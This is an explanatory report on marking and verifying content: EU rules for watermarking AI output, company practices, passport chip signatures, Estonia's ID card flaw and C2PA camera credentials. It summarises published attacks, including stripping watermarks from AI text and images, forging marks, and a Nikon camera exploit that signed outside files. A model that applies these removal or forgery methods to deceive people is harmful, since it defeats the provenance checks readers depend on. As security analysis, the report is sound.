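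Signatories to the code have to put at least two marks on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs: a signed record in the file and a hidden watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. Under the code, the duty covers plain text of more than 200 tokens, though the mark may be less reliable in shorter passages than in very long ones.

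The marking should survive ordinary handling as far as is technically feasible. The code's examples include compression, cropping, screenshots, filming a screen, paraphrasing and translation. Companies also have to test their marks against deliberate removal and copying, but they decide which attacks count as plausible.

The code calls for low error rates without giving a figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on their own tests, so two companies could comply with marks of very different strength. The vagueness is understandable, since Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, found no technique that was a complete solution in every setting. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years.

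### Who marks what in December 2026

The four companies below all have marking tools, but their coverage differs.

| Company | Text | Images and other files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hidden mark on most AI text | Hidden mark on most images, audio and video | Anyone, for images |
| OpenAI | Hidden mark on some output in the EU; optional for developers | Hidden mark and signed record on images; hidden mark on supported audio | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs |
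| Anthropic | Hidden mark, worldwide | Signed record on supported files | Anyone, for files; approved organisations, for text |
| Mistral | On in its assistant, off by default for developers | Signed record on supported files | Anyone |

Google was the first to start watermarking its AI output. Its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports more than 20 billion items marked since 2023. Information Age reports that the marks now cover most of Google's AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

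OpenAI adopted Google's image watermark in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). In October it announced that it would watermark text in the EU. Vappingo, an editing company, reports that the text watermark is called textGrain and covers eligible output from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers outside the EU can opt in.

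Anthropic applies its text mark worldwide because it cannot yet reliably limit the mark by region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models as old as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses among words.

Mistral, a French company, introduced marking on 2 December, the day of the EU's deadline for older systems. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in Vibe, its assistant. Developers who connect their own software to its models through the API have to switch marking on for each request. Mistral says this is because some of them may prefer to add their own marks. Some surely will, but others will leave the default alone, so text from the same model will be marked in some products but not in others.

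### Taking the mark off

Most tests of deliberate removal have used images. At NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, teams in the competition *Erasing the Invisible* tried to remove hidden marks while keeping the pictures intact. The winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, removed about 96% of the marks with negligible loss of quality. In one part, the teams didn't know the watermarking method.

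Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the watermarking method and no access to a detector. It defeated conventional watermarks with less damage to the images than earlier attacks. Semantic watermarks held up better, but after the attack, detectors found at most 43% of the marks from any method.

Kassis and Hengartner consider a mark useless at that point. That is fair for a single fake photograph, which would probably go undetected, but it seems too strong for an account that posts hundreds of AI pictures as genuine, because a platform needs to detect only a few of them to start looking at the account. The figures also don't apply directly to Google's system, since both projects mainly attacked methods that researchers had published.

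Watermarks are easier to remove from text because nobody has to preserve the exact words. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A person might need an hour to reword an essay, but another AI model can do it in seconds.

### Putting the mark on genuine work

False marking has had less attention, but the published results are just as discouraging. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could learn enough from a model's marked output to imitate the mark in other text. The attack cost less than $50 and worked more than 80% of the time on average, though it was tested on earlier methods than Google's. For images, *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needs only one marked picture to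 put the same mark on unrelated photographs. The semantic watermarks that best resist removal can therefore be among the easier ones to forge.

Someone can discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. EU law covers content that AI has manipulated as well as content it has generated, so a photograph of a real scene may properly receive an AI mark after someone uses an AI tool to tidy up the background. A politician who dislikes the photograph can then point to the mark and call the photograph a fake.

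In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) expect states to work hard at passing off their own output as an enemy's. There is little to gain from this now because few people check for watermarks. False marking will become more worthwhile if courts, newspapers and platforms start treating an AI watermark as strong evidence.

### Can any watermark withstand removal?

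In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. This holds even if the attacker knows nothing about the watermarking method and can't use the tool that detects the watermark.

The attack depends on three assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered text or picture is still a good answer to the original request. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. Finally, a long series of such changes must be able to lead from any good answer to practically any other.

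Under these assumptions, the attacker keeps changing the text or picture and discards any change that spoils it. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all the good answers, regardless of where it started. A useful watermark test must rarely flag content made without the key. If its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that it flags the attacker's final version is also about 1 in 1,000. Making the mark stronger doesn't help, because the argument holds for a mark of any strength.

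Zhang and colleagues used the method to remove three text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. They argue that the attacker's tools can be weaker than the model that made the text, and that the assumptions will become easier to meet as AI improves.

The second assumption is more doubtful. Another good answer to the same request may not suit the forger's purpose. Someone who needs a fake picture of a particular minister shaking someone's hand can't let the faces change, and a long legal text may have few good versions that small changes can reach. The proof also matters most when the marked model is much better than any unmarked one. If a free unmarked model is good enough, the forger can use that instead.

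Defenders of watermarks reply that a mark can be useful even if it can be removed. Most people who pass off AI work as their own are not determined attackers, and a little extra work will deter some of them. Canada's banknotes support this, because their metallic stripe apparently deterred hobbyist counterfeiters for years after professionals had learned to copy it.

Hobbyists couldn't easily copy what professional counterfeiters did, because they didn't have printing presses. But a program that removes watermarks can spread to anyone who can use a website. The difficulty of removing a watermark therefore protects against opportunists only until someone with more skill gives them an easy tool.

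### Who gets to read the mark

If a company makes its watermark reader public, forgers can alter a picture and check it repeatedly until the mark is gone, just as they can with a public AI detector. Gleichauf and Geer think a forger who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the company keeps the reader private, forgers can't test their changes this way, but the person who receives the flooded-station photograph in a group chat can't check it either.

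Letting anyone check for a watermark becomes a weakness when the forger wants to remove it. With banknotes, a shopkeeper and a counterfeiter can both hold a note up to the light, and this does little harm because the counterfeiter still has to make the watermark.

Under the EU code's compromise, the public must normally be able to check any content it may see, usually free of charge. The code also encourages limits on how often someone can use a reader. Companies may restrict readers for plain text to approved users, including regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable. Anthropic has restricted its reader this way, while Mistral's public page checks for both its text watermark and its signed records.

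Restricting access to approved users is less secure than it may seem, because the code gives unlimited checks to news organisations, universities, civil society groups and others. Forgers need only one careless or dishonest person among them to get access.

A more basic problem for ordinary users is that they don't know which company's reader to try. OpenAI's public tool, for example, looks only for signals associated with OpenAI's products. Signatories must adopt at least one solution by 2 February 2027. They could use a common method that lets other software send a file to the right reader, build a joint reader, or add a public signpost to the content that shows which reader to use. A signpost would make checking much quicker, but it would also show a forger which watermark to attack.

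Cryptographers have tried to make a watermark detector that is safe to publish. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze, Garg and colleagues proposed hiding a digital signature in the words of the text. Anyone can then check for the signature, but the published detector doesn't enable them to forge it. Forgers can still use the detector to test whether they have destroyed a signature. A signature is also more fragile than a statistical pattern because it has to be recovered exactly, though error-correcting codes can repair some of the damage.

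*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes another design, in which no practical program can tell marked text from the model's ordinary output without the key, so forgers can't learn the pattern by collecting examples. This protection depends on keeping the detector private or tightly controlled. Both designs make forgery harder, but neither lets everyone check for a mark while preventing forgers from testing whether they have removed it.

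### More makers than the printer industry had

Central banks could get dots onto most colour copiers by persuading a few Japanese manufacturers. The EU has far more companies to deal with, and many of the code's signatories only use AI systems that others make. Open models, which people can download, are a bigger difficulty. Gleichauf and Geer describe them as belonging to no jurisdiction and doubt that regulators can put much pressure on them.

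A company that hosts a model controls the software that every answer passes through, but anyone who downloads the model controls that software themselves. Mistral's customers who run its models themselves can use its marking tools, but must set up the marks and look after the keys. For open models, the code accepts a note in the documentation asking users not to remove signed records.

A developer can build the watermark into the model itself, so there is no separate watermarking step to delete. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues did this for an image generator in *The Stable Signature* (2023). In 2024, Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that further training could make the model produce only unmarked pictures while keeping their quality.

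Ink-jet printers are probably the best precedent for downloadable models. They apparently didn't add serial numbers to the page, and forgers used them far more than laser printers, perhaps mainly because they were cheap. Free models have the same appeal, so many forgers may avoid watermarks without trying to.

A company that hosts its own AI model can switch to a new watermark key for all new output within hours, whereas printer manufacturers couldn't easily change the dots on machines they had already sold. Gleichauf and Geer suggest keeping two watermarking methods in regular use so that one can take over if the other fails.

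They also warn that if the secret method leaks, all the marks made with it become untrustworthy. This applies less to SynthID-Text, whose method is public and whose security depends on the key. But anyone with a leaked key could still put the old mark on new text, and a text watermark of this kind doesn't show when the text was written. The EU code makes it harder to abandon the old mark, since a company that replaces its reader must ensure the new one recognises content marked earlier. The reader could report which key it found and warn that the key had leaked, but people would then have to discount every mark made with that key, including the genuine ones.

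## Passports with signed chips

Checking a digital signature takes only the public key, whereas checking a text watermark usually takes the secret one. States can therefore let every airport in the world check their signatures. Passports are one of the largest tests of this idea. *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (2018), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes industry estimates that more than a billion electronic passports were in circulation by 2018. The issuing state signs the chip in each passport under Document 9303, a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel.

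### What happens at the border

ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 11* (2015) describes what should happen after, for example, a border officer in Toronto lays the photo page of a traveller's Portuguese passport on a reader.

1. The reader scans the two lines of letters and digits at the foot of the page and uses them to unlock the chip. This keeps strangers from reading a closed passport through a bag. It also encrypts the radio link, which someone could otherwise overhear from several metres away.

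2. The chip sends its data, including a copy of the two printed lines and a photograph of the holder's face. It also sends a signed file that lists a hash of each piece of data.

3. The signed file includes a certificate for the document signer, the system that signed this passport. The reader checks that Portugal's national certificate authority issued it. The border agency must already have Portugal's national certificate from a source it trusts, because a forger could put any certificate on a chip.

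4. The reader uses the document signer's public key to check the signature. It then hashes the data and compares the results with the signed list.

5. If the chip supports it, the reader tests whether the chip is the original. It sends a random number, which the chip signs with a private key that never leaves its secure memory. The matching public key is among the data that Portugal signed.

6. The officer or an automatic gate compares the chip's data with the printed page, and its photograph with the traveller.

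Different checks catch different kinds of fraud.

| What the forger does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Replaces the photograph on a chip | The hash no longer matches |
| Signs the altered data with a homemade key | No national authority certified the key |
| Copies all the readable data to another chip | The test for an original chip |
| Breaks the chip | An officer who knows the passport should have a working one |
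| Uses a similar-looking person's passport | The comparison of faces |
| Gets a real passport with false papers | Nothing on the chip |

ICAO requires the signature on every chip, but the test for copied chips is optional for both the state that issues the passport and the state that checks it. In that test, the chip must respond to a random number with 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) possible values, so a forger can't prepare by recording a genuine chip's earlier responses.

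A signed answer can compromise privacy, because if the reader sends a number that encodes the date and place, the answer could later prove to others that the passport was there. In ICAO's alternative test, the chip and the reader each compute the same secret number, which the chip can do only if it holds the right private key. This lets the reader verify the chip without creating proof that could be shown to anyone else.

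A failed check does not by itself make a passport invalid. ICAO's *System Requirements*, guidance for border agencies, recommends that the officer's screen distinguish at least between success, failure and no response from a chip. If there is no response, the officer should find out whether the passport ought to have a chip, either by checking for the symbol on the cover or by confirming that the issuing country has only electronic passports in use. A dead chip is much more suspicious in a passport from such a country than in one from a country still changing over. The officer may still accept the passport based on its paper and printing, so a forger who can't make a valid chip has a reason to break one.

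### Signing keys and their lifetimes

ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 12* (2021) gives each issuing state a single national authority, with no world authority above it. The national authority certifies document signers, which sign the passports. This is simpler than the system for websites, where many companies can issue certificates through long chains.

ICAO recommends using each document signer's private key for no more than three months and then erasing it. Once the key is erased, a thief who breaks into the passport office can't use it to sign fakes. The matching certificate has to remain valid until the last passport signed with the key expires, so it must last 10 years and 3 months if passports are valid for 10 years. ICAO also recommends that states replace the national key every three to five years. A national certificate may therefore have to remain valid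 for more than 15 years, and border computers need several national certificates for each country.

A state that discovers a stolen signing key can revoke the key's certificate, but not the signature on an individual passport, so revocation affects every passport signed with that key. If a country issues 10 million passports a year and uses one document signer at a time for three months each, revoking one certificate affects 2.5 million passports. If it uses ten signers at a time and replaces each one monthly, revoking one certificate affects about 83,000. For this reason, ICAO suggests shorter periods and several signers for large issuers. Travellers can still use the affected passports, but officers have to rely on the other security features.

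States must distribute notice of a revocation within 48 hours and issue an updated list at least every 90 days, even if nothing has changed. ICAO accepts that notice may take longer to reach remote border posts. Still, border agencies have a clear duty to check for revocations, unlike the makers of the tools that missed Nikon's.

### Issued in 2007, checked in 2022

Putting signed chips in passports proved much easier than getting governments to check the signatures. A 2002 US law required visitors under the Visa Waiver Program, which allows short visits without a visa, to carry passports with chips. Countries in the program have had to issue them since 2007. But in 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security had no software to verify the signatures.

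In February 2018 Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill wrote to US Customs and Border Protection to complain that the agency still couldn't verify the signatures on passport chips. Wired reported that more than 100 countries offered passports with chips but fewer than half supported the signature check. The cryptographer Matthew Green told Wired that a signature provides no guarantee unless someone checks it.

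In 2006 Lukas Grunwald, a German security consultant, copied the data from a passport chip onto a blank chip. The state's signature remained valid on the copy, so only the optional test for copies could have exposed it. In 2008 the Dutch researcher Jeroen van Beek made a passport chip in the name of Elvis Presley and signed its data with a key he had made himself. A self-service reader at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport accepted it, evidently without tracing the key to a national certificate.

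The US border agency finally began checking signatures in June 2022, according to *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security, With New Tech*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. By the time the agency reported to Wyden, the system had validated more than 3 million passports and contributed to 12 arrests, or about one arrest for every 250,000 passports. The arrest rate is a poor measure of how many forgers the check deters, since those who know about it will stay away or try something else.

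The figures do show that such a check must very rarely fail a genuine passport. If one genuine passport in 1,000 had failed, officers would have had to question about 3,000 innocent travellers to find those 12 people. Technical faults can cause such failures. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that some valid passports rely on certificates that don't meet its specifications, and its guidance warns that treating every failure alike could send many travellers to a second inspection.

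### Sharing the keys

To check a foreign passport, a border agency needs the issuing country's national certificate and its list of revoked certificates. ICAO has run a shared collection of these, the Public Key Directory, since 2007. According to ICAO's list of joining dates, the directory had 6 participants at the start, 25 by the end of 2010 and 71 in March 2020. That month, Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes Master List of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication* reported that more than two-thirds of the world's states issued electronic passports. That is at least 129 of ICAO's 193 members, so roughly half of the issuing states had not joined.

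By June 2026 the directory had 110 participants, according to ICAO (2026), including the UN, the EU and Hong Kong as well as states. ICAO's rules recommend joining but don't require it. In 2025 its member states endorsed a resolution calling on everyone to join and use the data at their borders.

These numbers are only a rough guide to how many countries check signatures. Some countries get certificates directly from each other or download them for free without joining the directory. Others may upload their own certificates but never check the signatures on other countries' passports. In September 2026 ICAO was still asking existing participants to "redouble their efforts" to use the directory fully, which suggests that many don't.

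The gap between issuing chips and checking their signatures probably reflects who benefits. ICAO points out that issuing passports other countries can verify may help a country's citizens get visa-free travel, and countries in the US Visa Waiver Program risked losing that access if they didn't issue chips. A border agency that starts checking signatures has to buy software, keep certificates up to date and deal with false alarms, while one that doesn't can go on inspecting the paper as before. For years, nobody effectively compelled the US border agency to check the signatures.

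The first certificate from each country needs special care because anyone who planted a false one could sign passports in that country's name. States can send it through diplomatic channels, or by email if the recipient confirms it by a separate route, for example by comparing its hash with a printed copy sent by diplomatic mail. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), staff held 24 ceremonies to add national certificates in 2025. In 13 of them, a representative delivered the certificate to Montréal in person.

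### Impostors and wrongly issued passports

The signature shows that the data on a chip are what the issuing state put there, but not that the state correctly identified the applicant. *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, from the industry body Secure Identity Alliance, distinguishes between counterfeit passports, genuine passports obtained with a false application, and stolen blank passports.

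A signed chip helps against stolen blank passports, because the thief can print a name and photograph but can't sign matching data. It doesn't help against false applications. If someone applies with another person's birth certificate and the clerk believes it, the state signs the false identity, and the passport may then pass every check on the chip for the next ten years.

Borrowing a passport from someone who looks similar is often easier than forging one. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and those with more years in the job did no better.

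ICAO considers face-recognition software reliable against look-alikes, though that may be too optimistic for close relatives. But the software depends on the signature check. If a forger has replaced the chip's photograph with the impostor's and nobody checks the signature, the software will correctly report that the faces match.

A blended photograph gets around both checks. Two people merge their portraits into one picture that resembles each of them, and the one with the clean record uses it to apply for a passport. The passport is genuine, as are its name and signature, but either person may be able to travel on it. In 2018 German activists said they had obtained a passport whose photograph combined a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

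In *Fraudulent ID Using Face Morphs* (2017), Robertson, Kramer and Burton tested how well people spot such blends. Without a warning, people accepted an equal blend of two faces as a match for one of them 68% of the time. After a short briefing, the rate fell to 21%. A smartphone's face recognition accepted 27% of the blends. The tests used photographs and a phone from that time, so the rates at a modern border gate could be quite different.

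The most direct defence is to stop applicants from bringing their own photographs. Since May 2025, German passport offices have generally required a digital picture taken at the office or sent securely by an approved photographer. By the time a passport with a blended picture reaches a border, the state has already signed the picture, and the original portraits may not be available for comparison.

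Forgery has evidently not disappeared. Riehle (2025), in *Frontex Annual Risk Analysis 2025/2026*, reports that Frontex, the EU's border agency, saw forged documents increasing at air borders. Frontex's *Risk Analysis for 2026/2027* (2026) covers the year to the third quarter of 2027. According to VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks*, Frontex expects smugglers to respond to the EU's new entry and exit recording system with forged documents, fraudulently obtained ones and genuine ones carried by impostors.

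Fraud seems to have shifted only partly from forging passports to misusing real ones, because forgers can still copy passports from countries that don't use chips, or target borders where nobody checks the chip's signature. The size of the shift is hard to measure because an impostor who gets through is counted as an ordinary traveller.

### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Estonia had to deal with a fault in the Infineon chips, made by a German company, in its identity cards, which people use to log in to services and sign documents online. Researchers found that anyone with enough computing time could work out a card's private key from its public key.

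The cards used RSA, a method in which the public key contains a very large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers. RSA is secure only if nobody can find those primes from *N*. Generating large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software took a shortcut and built each one as

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*).

Here *M* is a fixed number, which for keys of the usual length is the product of the first 126 primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and *a* varied, so the primes used to make the keys were far less random than they should have been.

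An attacker can guess *a* and use a known algorithm to find *k*. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that helped design the repair, explains why this was practical. There are about 2²⁵⁴ possible values of *a*, too many to try, but the researchers could replace *M* with a smaller divisor of *M*, which left about 2³⁴ values, or 17 billion.

Breaking one key would take about 140 years on one processor, or five days on 10,000 of them, and use about $1,000 of electricity. Few petty criminals would do this to impersonate an ordinary cardholder, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford to do it to impersonate a minister.

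In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on 760,000 ID cards, equivalent to about half its population (ITPro, *Ex-Estonian president*). The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said there were no known cases of identity theft. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) puts the number of vulnerable cards at 800,000. This figure may be higher because some holders had updated their cards before the suspension.

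Estonia could repair the cards without replacing them because the chips also supported elliptic curves, another kind of cryptography that the flaw didn't affect. Cardholders could generate new keys and get new certificates at home, using a card reader and an internet connection. Estonia had built the update system earlier to correct badly coded certificates. The system struggled with so many cards at once, but designing, certifying and handing out new cards would have taken at least a year.

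Most signing programs already supported elliptic curves because Estonia's mobile-phone identity system had switched to them some years before. The government kept the update service open until the end of March 2018, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*.

Estonia also suspended the certificates, while other affected countries revoked them immediately. The Information System Authority says this let people fix their cards without much trouble. Documents already signed remained valid because Estonian signatures include a timestamp, which could prove that they were made before the flaw became public. Text watermarks can't prove that a text was marked before a flaw became public.

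The researchers themselves warned Estonia, after the official channels for reporting such flaws and the manufacturer's notices had failed to do so. An outside researcher also helped uncover a separate fault, in which the card manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, where it could have kept copies. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* reports that the police invalidated those cards' certificates.

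Travellers can't update their passports at home, so a country could not repair them that way. This will matter if quantum computers become powerful enough to break today's signatures, because a passport issued in late 2026 may still be in use in 2036. Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, considers the state's signature the most exposed part of the system. A forger who could compute a state's signing key could make fake passports that pass the check. Using a better algorithm on new passports would not protect those already issued.

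ICAO is working on replacement algorithms and considering longer keys and shorter validity periods for passports. Shorter validity would let a state withdraw a broken design sooner, but travellers would have to renew more often.

### Who pays for the checks

Sharing certificates is cheap. The directory's annual fee for 2026 is $18,421.85 per participant, down from $20,795 in 2025, and it should fall further as more states join. For a country that issues a million passports a year, the 2026 fee is less than two cents per passport. The 107 participants at the end of 2025 would together pay about $2 million.

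The larger costs are probably the chips, the secure signing facilities, the readers and the officers. In their 2018 letter, sent 11 years after the chips became compulsory, Wyden and McCaskill asked the US border agency to work out the true cost of the software it lacked.

Travellers pay for much of the system through passport fees. An American adult who renewed a passport in 2025 paid $130 for ten years, or $13 a year, and the chip accounts for only part of that. Some travellers are also delayed when a damaged chip or a missing certificate leads to a second inspection.

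### Why signatures suit passports

Few organisations can issue a passport. At the end of 2025, ICAO's master list contained 536 national certificates from 95 issuers, few enough for officials to deliver some by hand. If a state's certificate seems wrong, other governments know which government to contact. A trust list for every maker of cameras, phones and editing programs would be much harder to manage, and some of those makers might have no interest in keeping their keys safe.

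Governments can also require people to carry passports. A traveller without one usually can't board an international flight, so a country can replace its whole stock within about ten years by issuing only the new kind as old passports expire. People face no similar requirement to use signed photographs online, for example to join a group chat.

The state employs an officer to check passports at a desk, and doubtful cases can go to a specialist. The officer doesn't have to understand certificates, because the passport reader shows the result as a simple message. Most people who look at a news photograph have neither the equipment to check it nor a specialist to ask, though a newspaper's picture desk could have both.

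The officer can also compare the passport with the person holding it, so even a perfectly copied chip is little use to someone who doesn't resemble the photograph. The nearest equivalent for the picture of the flooded station would be to go to the station and look, which only a few people can do before the water drains away.

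## Cameras and software that sign pictures

A passport office signs its chips in a secure building that travellers never enter, but a camera has to sign pictures in the hands of its owner, who may be a forger. Most of the trouble with signing cameras has come from this, because the owner can study the software, take the camera apart or point it at something misleading, all unobserved.

### From the shutter to the viewer

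Suppose a press photographer takes the picture of the flooded station with a camera that attaches Content Credentials. The camera computes a hash of the image and writes a set of statements about the image, called assertions. C2PA lists 20 standard kinds of assertion and requires two of them in every record. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, contains the hash that ties the record to this file. The camera links the assertions together in a structure called the claim, which it signs with a secret key.

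The camera also attaches its certificate, so a checking tool can trace the key to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. If the camera is online, it can request confirmation of the time from a timestamp service, which must be on a separate trust list. It can also attach a message from the issuer confirming that the certificate is still valid.

The photographer then crops and brightens the picture. The editing program saves a new file with a new record, which refers to the camera's picture as an "ingredient". C2PA has three types of ingredient: a parent is an earlier version, a component is a part such as a clip in a longer video, and an input is material such as the prompt for an AI generator. By the time a newspaper publishes the picture, its history might look like this.

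| Signer | Action | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Created | None |
| Editing program | Cropped, exposure changed | The camera's picture |
| Newspaper | Published | The edited picture |

Real records can be much more detailed. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) compared the edits to one photograph with the data the software had recorded, which included the exact exposure setting and the camera body's serial number.

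A reader's checking tool starts with the newest record. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and follows the certificate to the trust list. But it can't recompute the hash of the camera's original, because the published file contains only the cropped version. The editing program checked the original when the photographer opened it and recorded the result, so the reader has to trust that the program did this properly. Apple (2026), which has built a rival system, objects that a viewer can't detect a failure in this chain.

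Checking a picture's record has become fairly easy. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, explains that Android users can press and hold a picture in a chat, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made". This takes little longer than holding a banknote up to the light, but it works only for files that still have a record.

### Stolen keys and a deceived camera

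Canon and Nikon sold cameras with image authentication long before C2PA existed. ElcomSoft, a company that makes forensic software, broke Canon's system in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that ElcomSoft extracted the secret keys from the cameras' firmware, the software built into them. Anyone with such a key could attach a valid mark to any picture, so the mark no longer proved that a picture was authentic.

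Passport offices reduce this risk by erasing each signing key after a few months. A camera can't do that if it signs every picture with the same key.

Nikon's newer system failed in September 2025 without anyone stealing a key. Adam Horshack had two Z6 III cameras, one set up to sign pictures and one not. The Z6 III has a multiple-exposure feature that lays one picture over another, and the first can be a file already on the memory card. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack chose a file from the non-signing camera, then took the second exposure on the signing camera with the lens cap on. The result looked like the unsigned picture, but it had a valid signature and passed an online check.

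Horshack then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a jet into Nikon's raw file format and did the same with it.

Every cryptographic step had worked. The camera computed the right hash and signed it with the right key, and the certificate belonged to a Nikon camera. The mistake came earlier, when the camera accepted an outside file as part of its own photograph. The signature proved that this camera had produced the file, but people took it as proof that the camera had photographed the scene. PetaPixel suggested a simple fix, either to stop signing multiple exposures or to refuse unsigned files as ingredients. But a manufacturer has to find every feature that lets outside files be signed this way, because a forger can use any one it misses.

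Nikon suspended the service and decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that early users could no longer rely on the credentials attached to their genuine pictures. Estonia had used timestamps to keep earlier signatures valid when its identity cards failed. Nikon had less reason to trust its earlier signatures, because the flaw had existed since the service began and exploiting it required no special computing power.

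### The security analysis of April 2026

The Nikon flaw was in one company's product, but Golaszewski and colleagues looked for faults in the standard itself. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the others are Neal Krawetz of the forensics company Hacker Factor and Edward Zieglar of the NSA. They examined version 2.2 of the specifications, several checking tools and C2PA's certification programme, and carried out the first formal analysis of the protocols, a mathematical search for ways an attacker could break them.

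One fault is that the data the camera signs does not refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp. The team did this to a test picture, and the checking tool displayed the new date without a warning. A timestamp service confirms only the current time, so a forger could probably make a picture of last spring's flood look as if it were taken this week, as long as the camera's certificate was still valid.

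C2PA describes a timestamp as proof that a file existed at a certain moment. That is still true after the swap, because last spring's picture still exists this week. But most people who see a date beside a photograph will assume the photograph was taken then.

Another fault is that the check for revoked certificates is optional. C2PA permits only one method, in which the checking tool asks the issuer about a particular certificate. This weakens privacy because the issuer learns which certificate somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have tools download a list of all revoked certificates, as border agencies do, so that the issuer learns nothing about the picture, but C2PA's specifications forbid such lists.

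C2PA's own solution is for the camera or editing program to request confirmation that its certificate is valid when it signs a picture, and to attach the answer to the record. This protects the viewer's privacy, but it wouldn't have stopped Horshack's pug picture. Nikon's certificate was valid when Horshack used it, and a forger has no reason to attach a newer answer once the certificate is no longer valid.

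The team also found that certified checking tools contradict each other, sometimes about whether AI made a picture. C2PA had answered earlier critics in September 2025 by distinguishing the standard from the products that implement it, and it relies on certification to catch faulty products. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification depends largely on what makers report about themselves, that nobody examines the code, and that checking tools have no defined security requirements. C2PA says certification includes an analysis of each signing product's design and current security. Both accounts may be accurate, since the evidence for that analysis can come from the maker and C2PA's published security requirements cover the tools that create credentials.

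The signature does not protect every part of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location out of the signed data so that photographers can delete it without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a certified tool displayed the false location. A forger could do the same to make a picture of a flooded station appear to come from another country. The researchers propose extra signatures, for example a separate one for the location, so that a photographer could delete it but nobody could alter it undetected.

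Finally, credentials can expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records even longer, for 22 months. C2PA points out that an archive can preserve a credential by adding a timestamp later, but only before the certificate expires.

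Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This seems right for a court with no other evidence, but it is probably too strict for a picture editor, who can treat the credential as one clue and also call the photographer.

All five faults look repairable because they come from choices in the standard, not from weak cryptography. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

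### Security levels and the Pixel 10

C2PA's certification programme gives signing products a security level, which the certificate records. A cautious newspaper could accept only pictures from products with the highest level. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, report that the Pixel Camera app reached Level 2, the highest so far, and that a mobile app can currently reach it only on Android. Pixel 10 phones add credentials to every picture the app takes, so photographers don't have to switch them on.

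The Pixel 10 also signs each picture with a different key, so that no one, including Google, can link two pictures by their certificates (Google, 2025). The phone can produce trusted timestamps itself, so a photographer in the flooded station can get one without a signal.

Nikon could revoke all its certificates at once, though only by harming honest users too. If Google learned that a Pixel had signed a fake, it could revoke the certificate for that picture. But the Pixel uses a new key for each picture to protect its owner's privacy, which would presumably make it hard to find the phone's other pictures.

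Phones like these keep their keys in secure hardware, which should prevent the kind of theft ElcomSoft carried out. But secure hardware does not guarantee that the picture came through the lens. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) presented an AI-generated image that passed the check as an unedited Pixel Camera photograph, although the key had never left the phone's secure hardware. The tested phones that Buchanan names are the Pixel 8a and 9a, both older than the Pixel 10.

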